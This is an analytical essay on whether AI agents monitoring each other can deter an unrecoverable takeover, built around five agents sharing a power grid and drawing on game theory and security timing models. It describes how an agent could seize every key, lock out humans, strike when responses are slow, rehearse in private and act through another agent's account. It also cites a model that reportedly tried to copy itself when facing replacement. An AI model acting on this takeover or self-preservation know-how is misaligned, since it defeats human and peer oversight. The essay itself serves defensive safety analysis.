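# Does mutual monitoring among AI agents deter defection when one defection is unrecoverable?

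## What mutual monitoring among AI agents is meant to do

Under mutual monitoring, AI agents observe one another's conduct and can respond to what they see. An AI agent here means a program that pursues a goal over many steps and acts on other systems with little human direction. Companies increasingly run such agents in settings they share with other companies' agents, and several writers on AI safety have proposed that the agents help police one another. The proposal is modeled on human practice, in which business partners read each other's accounts and nuclear powers have inspected each other's missiles.

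Suppose five AI agents run a regional electricity grid together. Each belongs to a different company and holds the control keys to one part of the grid. The companies compete and have given their agents different goals, but all five agents share a rule that none may take over another's part. Any agent could break this rule by quietly gathering the other four sets of keys, issuing new ones, and locking out the other agents and their human engineers. It would then also control the electricity powering its rivals' computers, so nobody could take the grid back. Game theorists use "defection" to mean breaking a shared rule for one's own gain and at the others' expense.

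The engineers can't guard well against such a takeover, because the agents issue commands far faster than people can read them. The other four agents see the same traffic, can understand it, and stand to lose their own parts of the grid, so it seems natural to ask them to keep watch.

### Brin's "reciprocal accountability"

David Brin, an astrophysicist and science-fiction novelist, has argued for several years for this idea, which he calls "reciprocal accountability". *Science as the ultimate accountability process* (Brin, 2025) describes it as people "keeping an eye on each other laterally" and speaking up about apparent mistakes.

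The fullest version of the argument is in Brin's *AI and consciousness* (2025). People seldom all make the same mistakes, so they can often see each other's errors while missing their own. Rulers through most of history silenced their critics and governed badly as a result. Societies did better once they combined free speech with a flatter social order, because the powerful could no longer escape criticism. Brin expects AI systems to avoid criticism much as kings did, and cites a safety evaluation in which OpenAI's o1 model tried to copy itself elsewhere when it faced replacement. Brin also expects humans to be too slow to check the reasoning of advanced AIs or catch their more persuasive mistakes. Brin concludes that people should reward AIs for tracking and denouncing one another, because other AIs will be able to keep up.

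For mutual monitoring to work, the AIs have to be separate individuals. In *Is AI Like the Internet, or Something Stranger?*, a set of short essays by Brin, Hanson, Godwin and others, Brin suggests that people "demand ID" from any AI that wants their business, as they do from humans who want their trust. Separate identities also make rivalry possible. In *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?*, Brin (2023) argues that AIs cannot be real rivals if one corporation or government controls them all, or if they merge into a single system. An AI that exposes a rival's faults could be rewarded with memory, processing power or access to resources in the physical world. Brin also suggests letting AIs that grow more capable and still behave well reproduce by splitting into smaller entities that can go on competing fairly, though he admits this could be tricky. On the grid, an agent that caught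 a neighbor copying keys might earn extra computing time.

Brin's favorite comparison for AI agents is with lawyers, whom society restrains by setting them against each other. He concedes in the 2023 essay that some AIs will try to cheat and seize everything. In *Contemplating Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he also allows that AIs might find it hard to stay separate enough to compete sincerely.

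The proposal gives the watchers two separate jobs. The first is to find errors, and even late criticism helps with this because somebody can still correct the mistake. The second is to restrain an agent that does wrong deliberately. Brin's human precedents do both, but mostly after the fact. A court hears a case once the wrong has happened, and a whistleblower collects a reward for reporting a fraud that is already under way. Both depend on the court and the reward fund surviving the offense, and comparable institutions may not survive a defection among five agents sharing a grid.

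The engineer Eric Drexler had already argued that diverse AI systems can check each other when Brin complained in 2025 that nobody in AI was discussing such methods. More detailed schemes soon followed. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes "whistleblower agents", some of them ordinary participants with a second objective of spotting violations by others. They would flag suspicious patterns, with a pool of bounties as the incentive. The flags need not be certain, because a fair chance of exposure may be enough to deter an agent.

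*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) gives a more practical reason for using peers. The usual way to supervise an untrusted AI is to have a weaker but trusted AI check its work. That is hard to arrange for every agent when many parties deploy agents in the same place and nobody is in charge of them all. The paper's simulations therefore let agents report each other for breaking the rules, and a report can lead to the offender's removal.

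### Why an agent would defect

Open conflict over the grid would hurt all five agents, yet each has a reason to start it. The standard model of this is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, uses it to study two countries that have agreed to pause AI development, either of which might secretly carry on. The payoffs carry over to the grid if the would-be defector counts as one player and the remaining four agents as the second.

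| What happens | Letter in Gan | Payoff to the agent | Textbook letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| It defects and nobody answers | T | 3.2 | T (temptation) |
| All cooperate | C | 2.5 | R (reward) |
| All are in open conflict | R | 1.0 | P (punishment) |
| It waits while another defects | S | 0.6 | S (sucker) |

The letters T, C, R and S here always have Gan's meanings. Gan uses R for the payoff from a contested race, which is bad for both sides, whereas in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, as in most textbooks, R is the reward for mutual cooperation.

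If the other four cooperate, an agent gets 2.5 by cooperating and 3.2 by defecting. If another agent is already defecting, the agent gets 0.6 by waiting and 1.0 by defecting too. Defecting is better for the agent in both cases, but when every agent reasons this way, each gets 1.0 instead of the 2.5 it would get if all cooperated.

Gan calculates the four payoffs from a few assumptions. Survival is worth 1 to each country. Full strategic control is worth a further 4, which the two split equally unless one advances while the other pauses, in which case the one that advances takes it all. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. The chance of a catastrophe that destroys everything of value is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Mutual restraint gives each country 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5, and an unanswered breakout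 gives the country that advances 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2. A contested race gives each 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0, and a country that pauses while the other takes control gets 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6. Most of the loss from a contested race therefore comes from the higher risk of catastrophe, which also falls on the defector.

These values are illustrative. Gan says that no evidence guides the figures for survival and control, and nobody has measured anything similar for AI agents. Only the order of the values, T > C > R > S, and the rough size of the gaps matter. An agent gains 0.7 over cooperation if its defection goes unanswered, but loses 1.5 if the defection ends in open conflict. An agent that fully expected the others to answer in time would therefore have no reason to defect.

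Outsiders can partly observe the interests behind a government's payoffs, but even an AI agent's owner may not know precisely what its training and instructions have led it to pursue. Ye and Steinhardt caution that the behavior of agents built on language models can shift unexpectedly, so the usual assumption that a player has fixed preferences may fail. The basic temptation to defect still shows up in practice. In experiments that Tewolde describes in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, recent language models consistently defected when they played a social dilemma only once.

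### How much time the watchers have

Whether the other four agents can respond to a defection depends on timing. If one agent starts copying its neighbors' keys at noon and needs ten hours to finish, it will lock everyone out at 10 p.m., and nobody will be able to undo that. The damage time, which runs from the start of a defection until it can no longer be undone, is ten hours in this case.

Once the other four know, they have to confirm the alarm, agree on what to do, and cancel the stolen keys. Suppose this response time is three hours. Subtracting it from the damage time leaves a response window of seven hours. The detection lag, which is the time from the start of the defection until a peer learns of it, has to fit inside that window, so a monitoring system can raise a correct alarm before the damage is done and still fail to prevent it. If one of the four notices at five in the afternoon,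 the lag is five hours and they can stop the takeover by eight. If it notices at eight, they are too late, because the takeover will be complete in two hours and they need three to stop it.

Better monitoring shortens only the detection lag. The damage time depends largely on how fast the defector works and how the grid is built, and the response time depends on how quickly four agents with different owners can agree. If they needed twelve hours to act, the window would be zero, so even an instant alarm would not help.

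### Punishment and denial

Writers on nuclear strategy distinguish two ways of deterring an attack, and both apply to the grid. Deterrence by punishment discourages an act by threatening a penalty afterwards. For example, the four agents might warn that any agent caught taking keys will lose its share of the grid's income for a year. The defector could still succeed, but the penalty is meant to make success not worth having. Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it likely to fail, for example because the keys are hard to copy or because the four can cancel them before the takeover is complete.

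Current proposals for AI agents include both deterrence by punishment and deterrence by denial. Removal in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations is a punishment, since the offender earns nothing in later rounds. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind plan for markets in which AI agents trade with each other, proposes giving each agent an unforgeable digital identity tied to its legal owner, which is close to the ID that Brin asks for. An agent would also put down a deposit before taking on a high-stakes task and lose it if an independent AI overseer verified that the agent had acted maliciously or negligently, which is deterrence by punishment. The plan also deters by denial, because it limits each agent to the actions its registered role requires and includes "circuit breakers" that automatically slow or halt activity when danger signs appear. Brin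 writes a good deal about paying the accuser but much less about what should happen to the accused, so reciprocal accountability could deter by punishment or by denial.

Monitoring can support both deterrence by punishment and deterrence by denial. An alarm is useful for punishment as long as the offender can still be punished, but for denial it has to come while there is still time to stop the defection. Evidence that monitored agents break fewer everyday rules is therefore weak evidence that monitoring would deter a takeover, because fear of a later penalty could explain the whole reduction.

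### When there is no afterwards

How useful the threat of punishment is depends on whether the harm is reversible. If an agent on the grid draws more than its share of power for a week, the others can read the meter and recover the loss by taking the same amount out of its next allotment.

Other harms are expensive to reverse. An agent that overloads a neighbor's transformers to win business for its owner may cause damage that takes months to repair. Some of the loss is permanent, because customers can't get back the months they went without power. But the other four agents still control their parts of the grid, so however expensive the damage, they can later shut the offender out, make its owner pay, and rebuild.

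Seizing the whole grid permanently is an unrecoverable defection because the others have no way to restore their position. In mathematics, an absorbing state is one that no later action can leave. Gan also uses the word "absorbing" for a secret advance that the other country discovers too late. In that model, nobody can impose a punishment after the breakout.

The usual threat works only if somebody can still carry out the punishment and the offender still has something that others can take away. A completed takeover removes both conditions. The agent that holds every key no longer needs its share of the income or its reputation among the other four, and it can probably ignore a claim on its deposit. A larger penalty does not help, because an agent that expects to succeed will give no weight to a fine that nobody could collect.

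Punishment can still help deter a takeover, because the attempt might fail. If the four agents catch it within the window, the defector gets about 1.0, the payoff of open conflict, instead of 3.2, and they can add a penalty. But this threat works only to the extent that the four are likely to stop the takeover in time, so it depends on denial. It also assumes that they notice the attempt, that they are willing to act, and that none of them is involved in the plan. The question is whether peer monitoring can, under those conditions, deter an agent that needs to succeed only once.

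## Why repeated play deters ordinary defections but not one that ends the game

The agents on the grid deal with each other every day, so an agent that cheats today will face four others tomorrow that know about it. Since the 1970s, economists have studied how far the prospect of retaliation can keep self-interested parties honest without a court or regulator. Their results suggest that it can deter most kinds of rule-breaking, even when the cheating comes to light late, but that it is much less effective when one defection can take away the others' power to retaliate.

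### How patient an agent has to be

Suppose one of five agents can earn 3.2 for a day, instead of 2.5, by drawing more than its share of power. Gan calculated these payoffs for a single decision, but they can stand for daily earnings here. The other four agents follow a grim trigger strategy, which means they cooperate until someone cheats and then stay in open conflict with the cheater permanently.

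An agent deciding whether to cheat weighs higher earnings today against lower earnings on every later day. Its discount factor, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that it gives to each day's earnings relative to those of the day before. If δ is 0.95, tomorrow's earnings count for 95 percent of today's, and those of the day after for about 90 percent. Keeping to the rule earns 2.5 a day forever, which is worth 2.5/(1 − δ), or 50. Cheating earns 3.2 today and 1.0 on every later day, which is worth 22.2, so the agent does better by keeping to the rule.

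For any payoffs, the threat of permanent retaliation deters cheating if

C/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δR/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and collecting terms gives

δ ≥ (T − C)/(T − R) = (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0) = 0.318.

The numerator is the gain from cheating for one day, and the denominator is the drop in payoff from successful cheating to open conflict. An agent that values tomorrow's payoff at least a third as much as today's will cooperate.

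*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) applies the same reasoning to five standard games and works out the threshold for each. In one, a seller earns 3 per period from good products and could earn 4 once by passing off a bad one, after which the buyer never buys again. The threshold is (4 − 3)/(4 − 0), or 0.25. In another, between a helper and a dependent party, the threshold is 0.5 because the helper, who does the punishing, must be patient enough to keep withholding help when giving in would earn more today.

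Patience is harder to define for an AI agent. Kinateder notes in *Delayed Perfect Monitoring in Repeated Games* (2009) that the discount factor, δ, can also stand for the probability that the game continues for another period. If an owner has a 5 percent chance of replacing its agent each day, and the agent cares only about what happens while it runs, the agent will behave as if δ were 0.95. If the chance of replacement is 70 percent, δ is 0.30 and the threat of retaliation no longer deters defection.

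Cooperation is even harder to sustain when agents know which day is the last. Nobody can retaliate after that day, so every agent defects on it. Conflict on the last day is then certain whatever happens the day before, so the agents have no reason to cooperate on the day before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) sets out this reasoning for a 15-round prisoner's dilemma. It also reports that when language models played such a game without knowing its length, average cooperation stayed between 89 and 95 percent through the final round. This is consistent with the theory, because players who expect the game to continue can have good reason to cooperate.

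However, not all language models respond to the future as the theory assumes. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) describes tournaments in which the chance that a match would end after any given round was 10 percent, 25 percent or, in a further test, 75 percent. Google's Gemini became harsher as that chance rose. After an opponent had cheated it, Gemini resumed cooperating 3.4 percent of the time when the chance was 10 percent and 1.7 percent of the time when it was 25 percent. At 75 percent, it defected. OpenAI's model became more forgiving between 10 and 25 percent, and in one tournament it never defected first. The threshold describes an agent that calculates as Gemini did. With other models, the threat of retaliation may add little to cooperation that would have occurred anyway, or may fail to deter defection when the formula predicts that it should.

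### What patient players can sustain

Grim trigger is only one way to keep an agreement going. The folk theorem, so named because game theorists knew it before anyone published it, is much more general. Fudenberg and Yamamoto (2009), in *The Folk Theorem for Irreducible Stochastic Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring*, say roughly that if the players are patient enough, any feasible, individually rational payoffs can arise in equilibrium. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only its own. Payoffs are feasible if some pattern of play would produce them, and individually rational if each player gets at least as much as it could guarantee itself whatever the others do. On the grid, that guaranteed amount is 1.0, because an agent that always defects never gets less.

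So patient agents could sustain full cooperation at 2.5 each, a lopsided bargain that left one side with 1.2, or permanent conflict. The theorem shows that repeated play makes cooperation possible, but it gives no reason to think the agents will settle on it.

The simplest versions of the theorem assume that every player sees every action at once. On the grid, the other four might not read the meter for days. Let L be the number of periods in which the cheater collects T before retaliation starts. If the others retaliate as soon as they learn of the cheating, L is the detection lag, and if they need time to respond, that time has to be added. The cheater now earns T for L periods and R from then on, so the threat deters if

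C ≥ (1 − δ^L)T + δ^L R, which simplifies to δ^L ≥ (T − C)/(T − R) = 0.318.

At a discount factor of 0.95, the agents can tolerate a lag of up to 22 periods, since 0.95^22 is 0.324 and 0.95^23 is 0.307. The limit is 113 periods at a discount factor of 0.99 and only 10 at 0.90.

It makes little difference that AI agents act much faster than people. An agent that acts every second goes through 1.9 million periods in 22 days, but its discount factor from one second to the next is also much closer to 1. Deterrence depends on how much the agent discounts the future over the whole detection lag. For ordinary cheating, slow detection is therefore a problem only if the lag is long compared with the agent's horizon.

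Deterrence is also easier if at least one peer notices a defection quickly. Kinateder gives an example with three players, in which each earns 3 when all cooperate. A lone defector earns 4 at first, 2 while only one of the others is retaliating, and 1 once both are. If everyone sees everything immediately, a discount factor of 0.333 is enough to deter defection. If two of the players see each other's actions one period late, the threshold for those two rises to 0.414. Longer delays raise it further, but never above 0.5 as long as at least one peer sees each player's actions immediately, because one prompt retaliator is enough to push the defector's earnings below 3. If every peer notices late, there is no such ceiling. With Gan's payoffs, a lag of 10 periods requires a discount factor of 0.892, and a lag of 100 requires 0.989.

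### Waiting before responding

Another difficulty is that agents may learn of a defection at different times. Suppose one agent on the grid overdraws, and a neighbor finds out on Monday and cuts that agent's supply. A third agent, which won't see the meter data until Thursday, sees only the neighbor's action and may mistake it for an unprovoked defection. If the third agent then retaliates against the neighbor, it could start a conflict among agents that had all meant to cooperate.

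Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers (2011), in *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags*, show that players can avoid this by waiting. If every observation arrives within K periods, the players can split the game into K + 1 interleaved "threads" and treat each as a separate game. When K is 2, the first thread is periods 1, 4, 7 and so on, the second starts 2, 5, 8, and the third starts 3, 6, 9. In each thread the players respond only to what happened earlier in that thread, so everyone has the relevant news before anyone acts on it.

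Each thread is then a repeated game without delays whose periods are further apart. Its discount factor is δ^(K+1), and the condition for the grid is the same as before with K + 1 in place of L. Sufficiently patient players can sustain any outcome with bounded delays that they could sustain with immediate observation, though they may need to be more patient.

The result is harder to prove if delays have no upper limit or if some observations never arrive. Fudenberg and colleagues show that it still holds for two players who see each other's actions almost perfectly, if the chance that an observation never arrives is small. For larger groups, they let players exchange messages about what they have seen, and any disagreement between the messages triggers permanent conflict. This version also requires that a player that has seen nothing think it unlikely that all the others have seen nothing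 too. Otherwise, it might do better by inventing a report. Fudenberg and colleagues don't know whether the two-player result extends to larger groups without messages, or how fast delays could grow as players become more patient.

A group of AI agents could meet several of these conditions. Time-stamped logs would show which period each observation belongs to, and agents can message each other almost instantly. But the strategy works only if delay is harmless. The four peers can wait a week to respond when an agent overdraws because the agent will still be there, with earnings to lose.

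### Why faster reports can weaken cooperation

*Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom, 1991) compares the effects of a lower interest rate (equivalent to more patience), shorter periods between decisions, and a shorter delay before information reaches the partners. When partners observe each other perfectly, all three changes have the same effect, and getting information sooner never reduces the scope for cooperation. When the evidence is noisy, more patience always widens that scope, but shorter periods and faster reporting narrow it if the interest rate is already low.

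Suppose, for example, that a meter on the grid gives a high reading on 10 percent of days when an agent takes its proper share and on 30 percent of days when it overdraws. The agent gains g from each day of overdrawing. If its peers see each day's reading immediately and penalize every high one, overdrawing raises the chance of a penalty by 20 percentage points, so the penalty must be at least 5g to deter overdrawing. Even with the smallest such penalty, an honest agent loses 5g on one day in ten, or 0.5g a day on average.

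Now suppose the readings arrive two days at a time and the peers penalize an agent only if both are high. An honest agent has a 1 percent chance of being penalized over the two days, and an agent that overdraws on one day has a 3 percent chance. The penalty has to rise to 50g, but the honest agent's average loss halves to 0.5g every two days. This arrangement would fail if each reading were released on the day it was taken, because an agent whose first reading was normal could overdraw on the second day without being penalized. The larger penalty also requires agents to be patient, since the most that peers can take from an agent is the value it places on future cooperation.

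Fudenberg and Levine (2005), in *Continuous Time Limits of Repeated Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring*, study a game between one long-lived player and a series of short-lived ones. If g is the gain from cheating, p the chance of punishing an honest player and q the chance of punishing a cheat, the honest player's loss from mistaken punishment is gp/(q − p). When the players check very often, sudden alarms that cheating makes more frequent can support some cooperation. Occasional proofs of good conduct can't, because even an honest player will usually produce none in a very short interval, so punishing their absence affects honest and dishonest players almost equally. Agents that check each other every second would therefore do better to watch for signs of theft than for signs of honesty.

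These findings suggest that when AI agents monitor each other for small, repeated violations and the evidence is ambiguous, a weekly summary may deter violations as well as continuous reporting does, with fewer innocent agents punished. Waiting to report makes sense only if the other agents can still act on the evidence at the end of the week.

### A defection that ends the game

Suppose the agent takes all the keys instead of drawing extra power. The grid moves into an absorbing state, in which the agent earns 3.2 every day for good and the others have no means of retaliating. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the takeover is immediate and certain to succeed. The agent now compares C/(1 − δ) with T/(1 − δ). Since both sides contain the same factor, the discount factor cancels, and the agent cooperates only if

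C ≥ T.

Because 2.5 is less than 3.2, this condition fails however patient the agent is. The formula for detection lags leads to the same conclusion. If retaliation never comes, L is infinite, and δ^L is zero for any discount factor below 1.

| Discount factor | Cooperate for good | Cheat once, then conflict | Take over the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 4.2 | 6.4 |
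| 0.95 | 50.0 | 22.2 | 64.0 |
| 0.99 | 250.0 | 102.2 | 320.0 |

At a discount factor of 0.30, ordinary cheating is slightly better than cooperation, by 3.63 to 3.57. As patience grows, cheating quickly becomes worse than cooperation because agents give more weight to future retaliation. A takeover is the best choice in every row, and its advantage over cooperation grows from 14 at a discount factor of 0.95 to 70 at 0.99, because a patient agent also gives more weight to the years of control ahead.

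Two things could still stop the agent. It might value continued cooperation more than permanent control, so that C is larger than T, but the other four agents have little influence over its goals. The takeover might also fail. The earlier fraction, 0.318, is now the chance of being stopped in time at which an attempt is no longer worth the risk.

### Games that can always return

In a stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, play is always in one of several states. The current state determines what the players can earn, and their actions influence which state comes next. On the grid, the state might include how full the shared batteries are and who holds which keys.

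Dutta (1995), in *A Folk Theorem for Stochastic Games*, proved a version of the folk theorem for many games of this kind, showing that patient players can sustain cooperation even though a deviation may change the state as well as the day's earnings. The result depends on conditions that Renault and Ziliotto summarize in *Limit equilibrium payoffs in Stochastic Games*. The payoffs that players can reach in the long run must not depend on the starting state, and neither must the lowest payoff to which the others can hold a player. The set of possible payoffs must also have "full dimension", which roughly means that the players can adjust one player's payoff without moving another's in step.

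Battery levels easily meet these conditions because the agents can charge or drain the batteries, so whether they start full or empty makes hardly any difference over ten years. Control of the keys doesn't meet them, because if one agent starts with every key, the other four can't reach the payoffs they had when each held its own, or push the controlling agent's earnings down to 1.0.

Fudenberg and Yamamoto's theorem applies only to irreducible games. A game is irreducible if, for any player and any two states, the other players can move the game from one state to the other with positive probability, possibly through intermediate states, whatever that player does. This means no single player can make the process irreversible, and it rules out absorbing states. The theorem also requires signals informative enough to distinguish one player's deviation from another's.

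The proof shows why it matters that the game returns to earlier states. It follows play from a given state until the game next comes back to that state. Until then, the players ignore the evidence about each other's conduct and act on the current state alone. When the state comes back, they reward or punish each other based on everything they saw in the meantime, and the prospect of this deters each player from defecting. After a takeover, the state in which five agents hold five sets of keys never comes back, so the players never carry out those rewards and punishments.

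Fudenberg and Yamamoto point out that any one-shot game is equivalent to the first period of a stochastic game that then moves into an absorbing state. Even if the grid agents have cooperated for years, the day on which one of them can seize everything is a one-shot game for that agent. It resembles the known last day, except that the defector chooses the date. A rule that removed any one agent's power to act irreversibly would let the theorem apply to the grid again, at least against a lone defector. The condition does not cover two agents that act together to lock out the other three.

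Irreducibility is a sufficient condition, so cooperation may still be possible without it, but the results are much less orderly. Renault and Ziliotto argued in *Hidden Stochastic Games and Limit Equilibrium Payoffs* (2014) that games with irreversible actions deserve study. In an example from their later paper, two players can share the gains equally only if one takes everything for N periods and the other takes everything from then on. Each gets exactly half if the discount factor δ satisfies δ^N = 1/2, which happens at 0.5, 0.707, 0.794 and so on up toward 1. At those values an even split is an equilibrium, but at any value in between, the only equilibrium leaves one player with nothing. As the players become more patient, cooperation therefore keeps appearing and disappearing, however close δ gets to 1.

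Renault and Ziliotto acknowledge that this example is fragile, because slightly changing the payoffs or letting the players toss a public coin would remove the effect. They give a second example that survives small changes in the payoffs. They conclude that a general folk theorem for stochastic games requires a further assumption, such as irreducibility. When agents share something that one of them could seize, we therefore cannot assume that enough patience will make cooperation possible.

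### When a takeover takes time

*A folk theorem for stochastic games with infrequent state changes* (Pęski and Wiseman, 2015) gives a more hopeful result for players who can adjust their actions very often while the state changes only occasionally. It does not assume irreducibility, and it allows several absorbing states that players can reach from the start. One example is a firm whose technological breakthrough lets it capture a market permanently. For most games of this kind with finitely many states, the paper identifies exactly which payoffs the players can sustain as periods become very short.

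The model limits how fast the state can change. As periods get shorter, the chance of a change in any one period shrinks in proportion, so a player that starts to defect can't count on reaching the absorbing state before the others have had many chances to respond. The grid looks similar, since agents there act every second and a takeover might need ten hours. But an agent that could seize every key in one step would break the model's assumption about speed. An agent that worked in secret would break another assumption, that players always know the current state and receive informative signals about each other's actions.

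The others also need an effective way to respond, however many chances they have. Pęski and Wiseman illustrate this with a two-player game that moves from a starting state into an absorbing one. By the usual calculation, player 2 could hold player 1 to a payoff of 0.5 in the starting state. But player 2 would have to keep punishing after the move, losing 2 per period, when it could stop and get at least zero. Player 1 knows that any outcome player 2 would accept in the absorbing state gives player 1 at least 4, so no threat can hold player 1 below 2.5 overall. They write that a low payoff today "is not an effective threat" if it probably leads to a state with high payoffs later.

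The same logic gives a rough test for the grid. Suppose the four peers detect an attempted takeover at once and resist as hard as they can, so that the attacker earns only 1.0 a day during the fight but has some chance each day of winning and earning 3.2 a day for good. At a discount factor of 0.95, fighting is better for the attacker than steady cooperation at 2.5 a day if its daily chance of winning is above about 11 percent. At 0.99, the threshold falls to just over 2 percent, because a more patient attacker will accept a longer fight. If resistance reduces the chance to zero, fighting brings only 1.0 a day, and the ordinary threat of retaliation works again.

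Deterrence also depends on whether the evidence comes before the change of state or only with it. In another of Pęski and Wiseman's examples, two players in a prisoner's dilemma learn nothing about each other's actions until the state changes, which reveals what each has just done. Cooperation fails if the gain from cheating is large compared with the rate at which such changes occur. Making the periods shorter does not help, because a change of state is very unlikely to expose a player that cheats for one short period. The game continues after the change, so punishment remains possible, but such late evidence deters no better than a single period of punishment would in an ordinary repeated game. On the grid, peers that learned of a theft only when the locks changed would have equally weak evidence and no way to punish the thief.

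### Small failure rates add up

So far we have assumed that agents defect only when they have something to gain. An AI agent may also defect because of a software fault, a corrupted instruction, or an attacker who gains control of it. Retaliation does not deter these defections, so the risk they pose depends on how often they happen.

Suppose ten agents share a larger grid, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per period of attempting a takeover regardless of the consequences. If these chances are independent, the probability that no agent attempts a takeover in 1,000 periods is 0.9999 to the power 10,000, or about 37 percent, so the probability of at least one attempt is about 63 percent. Over 5,000 periods, it is more than 99 percent.

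If the defections were recoverable, this would be a good record. The group would suffer one every 1,000 periods on average, and the other agents could correct it and carry on. But the first successful unrecoverable defection ends the arrangement for everyone. To keep the risk below 1 percent over 1,000 periods, each agent's chance of such a defection would have to be about one in a million per period. If a period is a second, 1,000 periods take less than 17 minutes.

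The 63 percent figure holds only if the agents fail independently. If all ten ran the same software and always failed together, the chance of a failure within 1,000 periods would fall to about 10 percent, but a failure would leave no honest agent to respond.

A heavier penalty would not change any of these numbers, but stopping attempts in progress would. If the failures are independent and the other agents block nine attempts out of ten, the risk over 1,000 periods falls from 63 percent to about 10 percent, or to 1 percent if they block 99 out of 100.

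## Detection time against damage time

To block a takeover, the other agents have to finish responding before the attacker finishes. First, something has to produce a signal, such as an unusual request for a neighbor's keys. The agents then have to work out who is behind it, decide what to do, and take a step that actually stops the attack. All of this has to happen within the damage time:

detection lag + response time < damage time.

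On the grid, the three-hour response might consist of an hour to confirm that a neighbor is copying keys and not doing routine maintenance, an hour and a half for four agents with different owners to agree, and half an hour to issue new keys. A delay in any step can use up the time that better detection saves. For instance, if the thief works through another agent's account, the others may first suspect the wrong neighbor. If the thief has already built a second way in, new keys won't keep it out, and the others will have to find that way in before the ten hours are up.

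### Guards, burglars and hackers

In the 1970s, designers of physical security systems were calculating the odds that a response would come before the damage was done. *EASI* (Bennett, 1977) describes a method from Sandia Laboratories in the United States that combines detection, assessment, communications, delay and response time, and could be run on a programmable hand calculator. Sandia National Labs' *PC-EASI. Adversary Sequence Interruption Model*, a later version for personal computers, defines the result as the probability that the guards arrive before the intruders complete their task. Each calculation covers only one route through the site, so the analyst also has to find the route on which the guards are least likely to arrive in time.

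The same idea entered computer security as "time-based security", which *Time-based security explained* (Schwartau, 1998) presented as a set of formulas. Schwartau's article for *Cyber Defense Magazine* gives the main formula as P > D + R, where P is how long a protective device holds off an attacker, D is the time to detect the attack, and R is the time to react. If P is the damage time, this is the same condition as for the grid.

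Schwartau argues that nobody knows how long a network's defenses will hold, and so cautiously sets P to zero. D + R is then how long an intruder has free access. In one example, a detector notices an attack in 10 seconds. It takes two minutes to notify somebody, five for that person to reach a place where they can act, and two to fix the problem. The intruder has 9 minutes and 10 seconds, and a detector twice as fast would shorten that by only five seconds. Schwartau calls reaction the most critical part of the scheme and says notification alone can take up to 64 hours.

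Free access is a good measure of the risk from a burglar, because a burglar can steal more the longer the police take. A takeover of the grid is different because the other agents can reverse it only until the attacker has the last key. A delay of 9 minutes and 10 seconds would do no lasting harm if the takeover needed ten minutes, but the other agents would lose the grid if it needed nine.

Even immediate detection may not be enough. *When to Invest in Security* (Farhang and Grossklags, 2017) recalls an Ethiopian Airlines co-pilot who hijacked a flight in February 2014 and told ground control. The plane landed in Geneva at 6:02 a.m. without a Swiss Air Force escort, because the air force did not operate before 8 a.m. on weekdays. An attacker that can choose when to act will choose a time when the response is slow, so the average response time can make a system look safer than it is.

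Farhang and Grossklags also looked for detection times in a public database of 5,856 data breaches. In the 150 malware and hacking incidents with an exact figure, victims took 198 days on average to discover the breach, and only a third discovered it within 60 days. Only five records said exactly how long the thieves took to extract the data, and four of these also gave a comparable discovery time. In all four, the thieves finished before the victims discovered the breach. The thefts took 2 days, 7 days, two weeks and two months, and discovery took 15 days, 10 days, a month and a year, respectively. These cases show that detection can be far too slow even when the theft takes weeks, but four cases are weak evidence, and a database of breaches will tend to leave out attacks that defenders stopped early.

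### Timeliness in nuclear safeguards

Nuclear inspectors also have limited time to catch a violation. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that states do not divert nuclear material from power stations and laboratories to weapons. Its agreements under the Non-Proliferation Treaty call for "timely detection" and for deterrence "by the risk of early detection". In 1980 the agency reported that an advisory group had provisionally recommended a definition of "timely" under which the detection time should be of the same order of magnitude as the conversion time, which is the time a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb.

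The 2001 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary gives the estimated conversion times and the agency's detection goals. These goals apply where the agency has not concluded that a state has declared all its nuclear material and activities.

| Material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Unirradiated compounds and mixtures of these | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
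| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

Each detection goal is at least as long as the longest estimated conversion time in its row. A state that took plutonium metal just after an inspection could finish the bomb parts in 10 days, almost three weeks before detection at the one-month limit. It would still have to assemble the bomb, since conversion time excludes transport and assembly. But the rule compares only detection time with conversion time and allows no time for other governments to respond.

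Part of the explanation may be that a state can still be punished after it builds its first bomb. An IAEA booklet from the early 1980s acknowledges that detection might not be a meaningful risk to a state that expected no effective sanctions. The sanctions it describes, such as a loss of assistance or the reactions of other governments, would mostly come later. The safeguards therefore rely partly on punishment, which would be useless against an agent that had taken the whole grid.

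The safeguards' cautious way of estimating damage time would still help AI agents monitor one another. In its 2022 glossary, the IAEA assumes that the state has already built the necessary plants, tested its processes with substitute materials, and made all the non-nuclear parts. An AI agent could likewise spend weeks rehearsing a takeover on a private copy of the grid's software, and its peers might see only the last few minutes. Those peers should base the damage time on what a fully prepared agent could do after its first visible step.

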